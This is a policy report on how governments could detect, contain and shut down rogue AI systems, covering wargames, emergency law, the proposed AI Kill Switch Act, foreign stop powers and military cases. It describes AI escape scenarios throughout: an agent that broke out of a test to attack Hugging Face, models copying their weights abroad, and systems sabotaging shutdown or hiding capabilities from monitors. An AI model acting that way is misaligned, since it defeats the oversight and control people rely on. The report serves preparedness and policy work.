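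The results also depend on who plays. RAND's figures for the four Robot Insurgency games add up to 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts. One game had only current and former officials, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The list leaves out the Department of Homeland Security, even though its cybersecurity agency, CISA, under the federal cyber plan would lead efforts to help victims.

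Most of the 50 participants were there because they worked on AI or national security. They probably understood the threat better than a real cabinet would, and may have taken it more seriously. RAND paid for the games partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund other work on catastrophic AI risks. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

A discussion can't show whether a plan would work in practice. When a player recommends isolating a data centre, nobody has to find its operator, check the legal position or make sure the contact details are current. Players can also ask for new capabilities without paying for them. Smith and colleagues plan to address part of this by rerunning the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If players' decisions did not improve, the government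 would have a reason to spend its money elsewhere.

Players in all three exercises, which involved a rogue agent, a claim of AGI and a misused commercial model, wanted governments to be better at assessing AI systems. The European officials wanted technical experts independent of the developer, while some Robot Insurgency players suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies. RAND helped design all three games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because it was the developer that identified the source.

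The players believed that the United States had no plan for a rogue agent, and this is useful evidence too, since some of them had held senior national security posts. But they were speaking in spring 2025, and any of them who knew of a classified plan could not have described it in a game with published results.

### Research games and government drills

All the RAND games are research exercises meant to find out what a plan should contain, and they succeed if the players discover a problem nobody had thought of. In a drill, officials practise a plan they already have, preferably from their own desks, and someone checks whether they followed it and whether it worked. Reactor operators and county officials hold such drills every two years, and federal evaluators grade them.

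In the EU's Cyber Europe drill on 10 and 11 June 2026, more than 5,000 people from national agencies, EU bodies and industry responded to simulated attacks on railways and ports, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. They practised the EU's updated blueprint for cyber crises and used its Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of emergency responders, for the first time. Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks* notes that the exercise covered technical, operational and political decisions.

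Governments have also held exercises that involve AI, but the published ones have mostly treated AI systems as targets. In June 2024, CISA ran the first tabletop exercise in which US officials and companies jointly simulated an attack on an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants told Axios that responding to such an attack would need a different playbook from responding to an ordinary hack.

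At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a crisis exercise in which attackers corrupted the data used to train an AI system. *AI & Cyber* (2025), the agency's briefing for facilitators, includes both opportunistic criminals and a state-backed attacker, and one of the victims is a fictional national airport.

In 2026, the US Army held a wargame with industry on using AI agents as defenders. General Eubank told reporters afterward that he had written down 19 lessons and "none of them are a product" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The biggest was that Army Cyber Command must decide how much risk to accept when it uses AI agents.

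| Exercise | What participants rehearsed | Did it test an existing plan? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's AGI games | Rogue agents, a race to AGI, an engineered virus and other crises | No |
| European games, 2026 | Criminal misuse of an AI model | No |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Possible futures for 2030 | No |
| CISA exercise, 2024 | An attack on an AI system | Not clear from public accounts |
| French exercise, 2025 | Attacks on AI systems | Not clear from public accounts |
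| Cyber Europe, 2026 | Attacks on railways and ports | Yes, the EU's cyber blueprint |

None of these public accounts describes a government practicing a plan for loss of control of an AI system. Such a drill may have taken place in secret or attracted little attention. A high grade in the World Internet Conference's survey wouldn't prove that one took place, because the survey counts exercises with any AI scenario.

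Governments can practise parts of a plan before the whole plan is finished. For example, an official could send a test warning late on a Friday night to the address that AI developers are supposed to use, and time the reply. Australia had an unplanned test of this kind when a real breach occurred.

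## Could a government shut down a frontier AI system?

To shut down a model, a government needs the legal power and a practical means. A quick reply to a test warning on a Friday night would show that someone is on duty, but not that this person could get a model switched off. If a model runs only in data centres that its developer controls, the company's engineers can stop it quickly, but no existing American statute clearly lets an official order them to. Once copies are running elsewhere, an order to the developer would not stop them.

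### What existing American law might reach

The three emergency statutes the US government would most likely use date from 1934, 1950 and 1977, and Congress wrote them for telephones, factories and foreign assets. Each could help in an AI crisis, but using any of them to stop a model would require a broad reading of the law.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders when national defence requires it. The president can also direct how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In an AI emergency, officials could use the act to make a cloud company or a security firm do the government's work first. They could also demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers to share safety test results. But the act is meant to get things made and delivered. A government lawyer might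 argue that the president could shut down a model indirectly, by allocating all of a data centre's computing power to defence work, but a judge might not accept this. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then freeze foreign-owned property and forbid Americans to deal with particular people or firms. If a foreign state stole model weights, the president could use these powers against the thief and any company that hosted the stolen copy. The act is much less suited to an accident at a Californian company. It also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on those exemptions when they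 blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemptions also cover a model's answers, or even its published weights.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the power behind some of the president's secret draft orders, might let the president cut a data centre's connections, but the model would keep running inside. Isolating a dangerous model would still help a great deal, though it would also disconnect everyone else who used the same lines. The section covers wire communications only in a state or threat of war, but its rules on radio, which could apply to mobile networks, require only a national emergency. Courts have not settled whether the section covers the internet.

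### Why Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5

The US government has come closest to shutting down a frontier model with a June 2026 order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, later said the Commerce Department had temporarily restricted the models because of their hacking abilities, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

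The order only limited who could use the models. Anthropic chose to shut them down completely, perhaps because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

The Commerce Department administers export controls, which treat the release of sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Judging by its terms, the June order was probably an export-control measure, since it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. If so, the department can act fairly quickly by writing to a single company to tell it that it needs a licence. But export controls only restrict access by foreigners, so they would not stop a company from running a dangerous model with American staff. It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, since the weights never leave the data centre. A company that wanted to keep its model running could have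 gone to court over that.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give the government clearer authority. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

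The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary would revise these definitions every year.

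Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of four things:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million
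- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second of these four definitions requires harm. The secretary could therefore act at once in the earlier case of an agent that copied its weights to a foreign server, whereas the American cyber plan would require officials to rate the visible damage first. But the fourth definition is nearly as loose as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it includes a system that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context". None of the four would apply if a spy stole the weights and the model did not misbehave.

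An emergency order would then go through these steps.

1. The secretary, acting through the head of CISA and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders action in proportion to the danger, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has finished.
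4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or other evidence, and the secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response. A company might first slow the model down or give it less computing power, then disable one of its abilities, then suspend it, and finally shut it down. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The company could start these steps when there was evidence of a credible risk, but an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, so an official who learned that a model was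 about to escape would have to rely on the company to follow its own plan.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times what a company that only just met the revenue threshold earns from the system in a day. The largest developers could bear the fine much more easily, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order might matter more for them.

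### Would it work?

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that made it famous. Covered incidents have to take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The unreleased model that carried out most of it wasn't available to customers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, which might also have put the attack outside the bill. On the first objection, government lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent that has broken into another company has left any such environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the developer's lawyers could argue that the exemption still applied. The safest fix would be to state that an exercise stops being a test once it reaches someone else's computers,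 and to include models that a company uses only internally.

Critics object to the idea of a shutdown law. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety.

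The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the charge that it was a knee-jerk reaction is unfair. Thierer's doubt about speed is stronger, because the secretary must consult two other officials and make a formal determination, and the work would fall to an already depleted CISA. Still, an order that took a day would be useful in a week-long crisis, and the Hugging Face attack lasted three days.

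Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that makes them impossible to shut down, and that he would rather see mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Monitoring would have helped more than a shutdown order in 2026, when companies took weeks to discover what their agents had done. But his point about present systems is a weak objection to a shutdown order, which is designed for models that people can still shut down and would be useful if a company didn't want to do so.

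### The other bills, and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced models to include a way for people to shut the models down. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Of the six elements on the checklist, the bill would supply the means to act but no legal authority, so it would not help the government if a company refused to use its switch.

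Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. He warned that an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill partly meet Paul's objection, but a large software company that built its products on another company's frontier model might still be covered.

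The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. Officials could act before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't allow, but they would have to judge what counts as imminent.

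None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Kennedy's bill had not passed the Senate. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which proposals could pass.

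Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. President Trump, who promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, could still veto a bill. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Stop powers in Europe and Britain

The European Union already has the legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product built on a model, normally within 15 working days.

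The Commission's procedure is better suited to handling a dangerous product than an emergency. The Commission can evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it intervenes, and the act sets no deadline measured in hours. Its power also depends on the model being on the European market. If a Californian company withdrew its model from Europe, it could keep running it everywhere else, and a model that the company used only for its own research in California would usually fall outside the act.

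Britain has no law aimed at stopping AI systems, but its Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is much broader than any of the American statutes. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, communications, energy or the supply of money. Ministers can act when an emergency is about to begin. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, so they could presumably order a British data centre to switch off a model.

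Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. Their regulations would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers could make new ones. The regulations could not create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, which might not deter the head of a large company. They also would not apply abroad, where most frontier models run. Ministers have been reluctant to use the act. For Covid-19, they asked Parliament for the Coronavirus Act instead.

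| Power | Who decides | Can officials act before anyone is hurt? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Yes | Restrict foreign access, not the running of a model |
| Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland security secretary | Yes, after some kinds of misbehaviour | Unreleased and open-weight models |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce secretary | Yes, if the risk is imminent | No agreed test of "imminent" |
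| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Models outside the European market |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Yes, if an emergency is about to occur | Companies and computers abroad |

### Who should limit the power to stop?

Making it easier for a government to switch off an AI system also makes that power easier to misuse. An official might silence a company that had annoyed the president, or use a minor incident to help a competitor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument about state governors. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These laws may allow a governor who has declared an emergency to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato fears that public alarm about AI will make such declarations seem normal before a real emergency occurs.

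Under the proposal, states would define the trigger for an emergency declaration objectively, for example through findings by a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the tools that governors could use in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

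Legislators who wait for proof of an emergency will write the law in the middle of one, when they are frightened and have little time to read it. Cato largely agrees. It points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and Cato says the delay made them needlessly partisan. Its argument therefore supports passing a narrow law now rather than having none.

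Independent evidence is the hardest of Cato's conditions to meet. Even the outside researchers who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack did not establish when the company had learned of it. A government that waited for findings like theirs would miss the best time to act. A better rule would allow a temporary order based on the developer's own evidence, which would lapse unless independent experts confirmed the danger within a week or two.

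The Kill Switch Act meets some of these conditions. It lists the kinds of AI behaviour that can lead to an order, requires orders to be proportionate and allows an appeal to a court. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, and Congress would receive a report but would not vote. British ministers, who have far wider powers, would need Parliament's approval within a week.

### A model on its developer's servers

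How hard it is to shut down a model in practice depends on where it is running. A model is easiest to shut down if it exists only on machines its developer controls. Engineers can stop it from answering requests, cancel users' access or turn off the computers. A prepared company should be able to do this within minutes or hours. It might take longer if the developer rents computers from several cloud companies, or if those companies also sell access to the model, because each would have to stop the copies on its own machines. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can switch off a leading model for everyone.

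Officials would mainly need to know whom to call and what to ask for. If the company refused, they would have to rely on the uncertain statutes above, public pressure or, in the extreme case, force. But a company facing a plausible catastrophe would have strong reasons to cooperate, including the lawsuits that would follow if it didn't.

Deciding how much to switch off is the difficult part. A business may have built a frontier model into its customer service, programming or accounts, and may get no warning of a shutdown. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt such work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, adds that smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. An AI agent might also stop halfway through a payment or software update, and somebody would then have to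 work out what it had finished.

A shutdown might even weaken the response to the crisis. Hugging Face used an AI model to help fight off the July attack. If officials switched off a popular model during a wave of AI-driven hacking, hospitals and banks that relied on it for defence might lose that protection while the attackers continued using a different model.

A graduated order could avoid some of this damage. For example, a company might block a model from using the internet but keep it available for summarising documents, or move hospitals to an earlier version first. Moving to an earlier version works only if that version doesn't have the same fault and the company has enough spare computers to run it. Customers also need to prepare. Of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real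 time. Guccione recommends that organisations list every process that depends on a model and prepare a fallback for the most important ones. A government could do the same for essential services before it needed to issue an order.

### Copies on unknown machines

If somebody steals a model's weights, or the model copies them elsewhere, the developer can still close the original breach, pause similar models and preserve a copy of the weights to help investigators recognise other copies.

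Investigators would then have to find the missing copy. A full-sized frontier model needs far more specialised hardware than an ordinary laptop contains, so they could start by asking companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips to look for unfamiliar customers or unexplained activity. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommends that governments and developers share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. Officials would lose days if they had to collect that information after an escape.

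What happened next would depend on who owned the machine.

- **A cooperative company in the same country** could disconnect it within hours of a convincing phone call.
- **An uncooperative or unaware owner in the United States** would require a judge. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed a warrant for remote searches of computers whose location somebody has concealed. In 2021, the FBI used court approval to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers after the attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers. It did so without asking the owners first. Removing a model that was still running and could react would be harder.
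- **A company abroad** might help voluntarily within a day. If it refused, a formal request to its government could take weeks or months.
- **A hostile state's own data centre** would be out of reach of any court order. A government would be left with diplomacy, secret operations or military action.

Switching off one rented server would do little harm to anyone else. But if investigators could trace the model only to a particular cloud company or region, they might consider disconnecting all of it, which would also cut off shops, hospitals and government websites that had nothing to do with the model.

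Officials could also declare success too early. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident from getting worse, from "threat neutralisation", which removes the danger before anyone restores normal service. If responders reconnected the network while a working copy of the AI system remained, they would face the same threat again, after all the disruption of the shutdown. A plan would therefore need a rule for when to restore service, and none of the American documents or bills contains one for copies outside the company.

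Speed matters more here than in any other case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### An open-weight model

With an open-weight model, investigators know from the start that copies are widespread. The developer can remove the file from its website, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take it down within hours. Cloud companies could stop offering the model to customers. None of this affects the copies people have already downloaded, and someone would probably put the file back online.

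The Kill Switch Act is badly suited to models whose weights have been published. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million from it, so a developer that only published its weights might not qualify. The actions it lists, such as cutting off users, depend on someone controlling access. When updating the definitions, the secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights, so a later rule might cover more developers, but it couldn't give them back control. Lieu had other models in mind when he argued for the bill, blaming unauthorised hacks on "advanced closed-weight models" in an interview quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

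In Europe, the Commission could ask the developer of an open-weight model to withdraw or recall it, but someone who wants to misuse the model has reason to keep the faulty version, unlike a car owner who wants a fault repaired. A government could also ban possession and prosecute people it caught, which would quickly deter ordinary companies but have little effect on determined criminals.

Most services that depend on an open-weight model would keep running, at least at first, because companies with their own copies don't need the developer's permission to use them. An open-weight model may also be the best available replacement when a closed one goes offline. If a government ordered companies to stop using a popular open-weight model, each would have to find every product that contained it. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and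 networks as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said.

The table gives rough estimates for the three cases. They assume officials have already recognised the danger, and recognising it may take longer than the shutdown.

| Where the model is | Who can act | How fast | What else would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Minutes to hours if they cooperate | Every service that depends on the model and has no backup |
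| On unknown machines | Hosting companies, police and courts, often in several countries | Hours for a known, helpful host; months or never for others | Little if the search is precise; unrelated services if it isn't |
| Published for download | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Hours to limit new downloads; never for all copies | Products built on the model, if their makers obey |

For an open-weight model, officials would probably do more good by protecting the likely targets than by trying to shut the model down. They could tell companies which security flaws to fix, ask the firms that make DNA to check orders more closely, and put hospitals on alert.

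### Could anyone stop a rogue AI worldwide?

The most extreme case is a hostile AI system with working copies in many countries. Police could not visit the machines one at a time, so a few researchers have asked whether governments could attack what all the copies depend on. Gruetzemacher lists five dependencies: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He proposes three classes of response to an adversarial system. The lowest is closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, with help from other countries. The highest is cutting off electricity or industrial production and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

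A 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer examined three technical options for countering a rogue AI globally. Vermeer found serious problems with each and concluded that existing tools might not be effective once such a system had spread around the world.

Governments could fight a rogue AI system with other AI, releasing specialised programs to hunt it down or occupy the computers it needs. They would have to build these programs beforehand and trust them to operate on other people's machines. A program powerful enough to defeat the rogue system might cause the same kind of emergency, but one with narrower abilities might fail to stop it.

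No single government or company runs the internet, and engineers designed it to route around failures. Shutting it down worldwide would therefore require many governments and network operators to act together, probably within hours. Copies of the AI system inside a data centre could keep running without an internet connection. The shutdown would also stop payments and deliveries and make it harder for responders to communicate.

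A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an **electromagnetic pulse** that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Governments would need many explosions to cover the world, couldn't be sure of destroying protected equipment, and might start a nuclear war if another country mistook the first explosion for an attack. The pulses would also cut power to hospitals and water systems.

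Planners can still use these options to see how much worse the choices become after the first days. A president who failed to get one foreign server switched off might, in the worst case, be asking a few weeks later which parts of the country could manage without power.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown in time if they expect the country to get through it. So he recommends backup arrangements for food, medicine and electricity, and physical switches that let people shut down energy systems quickly. Most of these measures would also be useful in a flood, a cyberattack or a war, unlike a weapon against a rogue AI.

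## What role would the armed forces have?

A president might turn to the armed forces if a hostile state's data centre were running a stolen model, because a court order would have no force there. The president might also want them to take over a company's AI system, or need them to shut down one of the military's own. In 2026, the US military fought an AI company in court over limits on the use of the company's models. It also reportedly nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

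### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide how it used them, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

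In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to accept his terms, Common Dreams reported. That week he also proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves to Blacklist AI Company in Escalating National Security Clash* quotes him accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

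The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two answers.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won on four of its five claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing the company for criticising them | Claude's built-in restrictions gave officials reason to doubt it would do authorised work |
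| Effect | Blocks one designation permanently | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said that under the law before them, the company's actions mattered but its motives didn't. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

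### Why this was not a takeover

The dispute shows that the government can hurt an AI company quickly, at least until a judge intervenes, but not that it can take charge of an AI system. The designation gave officials no control over Anthropic's weights, engineers or data centres. If one of Anthropic's models had been out of control, blacklisting the company would have left the model running for other customers and driven away the people who understood it best.

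Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer, but he wanted Anthropic to supply its technology, not hand over its operations, and he didn't carry out the threat. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, pointed out that his proposal treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

Seizing a data centre would be legally much harder. In 1952, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Military Selective Service Act does let a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order to supply the armed forces, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps federal troops from enforcing domestic law unless Congress has authorised it.

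With a lawful order, soldiers could guard a data centre or cut its power, but they would need the company's engineers to help investigate the model or run it safely. Soldiers holding the building would have less control over the model than the Atomic Energy Commission had over the early bombs, because the commission also hired the people who understood the bombs.

The military has some control over the copies of AI models already in its own systems. Lin found that Anthropic had no "backdoor" access to models deployed in national security systems. If a company discovered a dangerous fault in such a model, it would have to ask the military, or whoever ran the computers, to switch the model off.

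President Trump extended this principle in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It requires contracts to prohibit suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical AI without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

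The rule on disabling systems protects a unit that depends on a model in combat. But it could delay the company's response to a real fault, so a contingency plan would have to name an official who could approve a shutdown at any hour.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

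The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the need is urgent.

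The 2023 directive also sets rules for stopping an autonomous weapon, such as a missile or an armed drone. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator what to do. Its controls must give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.

But the 2023 version exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military AI agent that broke into computers, even though the AI incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents of that kind. The directive may have changed since, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that.

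*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition of a weapon system. Software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that carries out the attack. This would close an important gap, since an error in that software could misdirect many weapons at once. A general-purpose chatbot that helps an analyst write a report might still not qualify.

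### Human control of nuclear weapons

US policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to take deliberate action before a nuclear order takes effect.

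These are statements of policy, and a later president could change the first and ignore the last. A rival would also find them hard to verify. Still, both governments have good reason to follow them, because neither president would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

The part about "informing" a decision is the hardest to carry out. A president could make the choice alone and still rely on an AI system's mistaken warning. During NORAD's false alarm in 1979, officers could check the satellites and radars directly. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into one assessment, that check would be harder unless officers kept access to the original data.

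### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military then found that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

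The mistake passed through several stages, according to The Indian Express's summary of CNN's findings, *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with classified intercepts and public information.
2. The chatbot misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
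4. The report circulated through the military, which began preparing an operation.
5. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the error.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* notes that four of CNN's sources described the move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and two that aircraft were already in the air. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

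The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the story to the Department of War, apparently by mistake, since CNN relied on unnamed sources. In early October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the incident as not independently verified. Four sources make it likely that something serious happened, but outsiders can't check how close the boarding came to happening.

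It is also uncertain how bad the consequences would have been. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required several more decisions by both governments, any of which might have ended the crisis.

An incident in 1993 suggests how the one in 2026 might have ended. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. No AI was involved in the mistake, and the two countries didn't fight. But diplomats had weeks to arrange that inspection, whereas in 2026 the military was apparently about to board a ship by force.

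The safeguard that worked was a person who checked the evidence behind the report. This happened only shortly before the operation was due to begin, and it may have depended on luck. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

Some of the other safeguards would not have applied at all.

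| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the operation? |
|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | No, because a chatbot is not a weapon |
| Human control of nuclear use | No, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon |
| A person in charge of the operation | Not alone, because that person had a false report |
| An emergency off switch | Only if somebody had already noticed the error |
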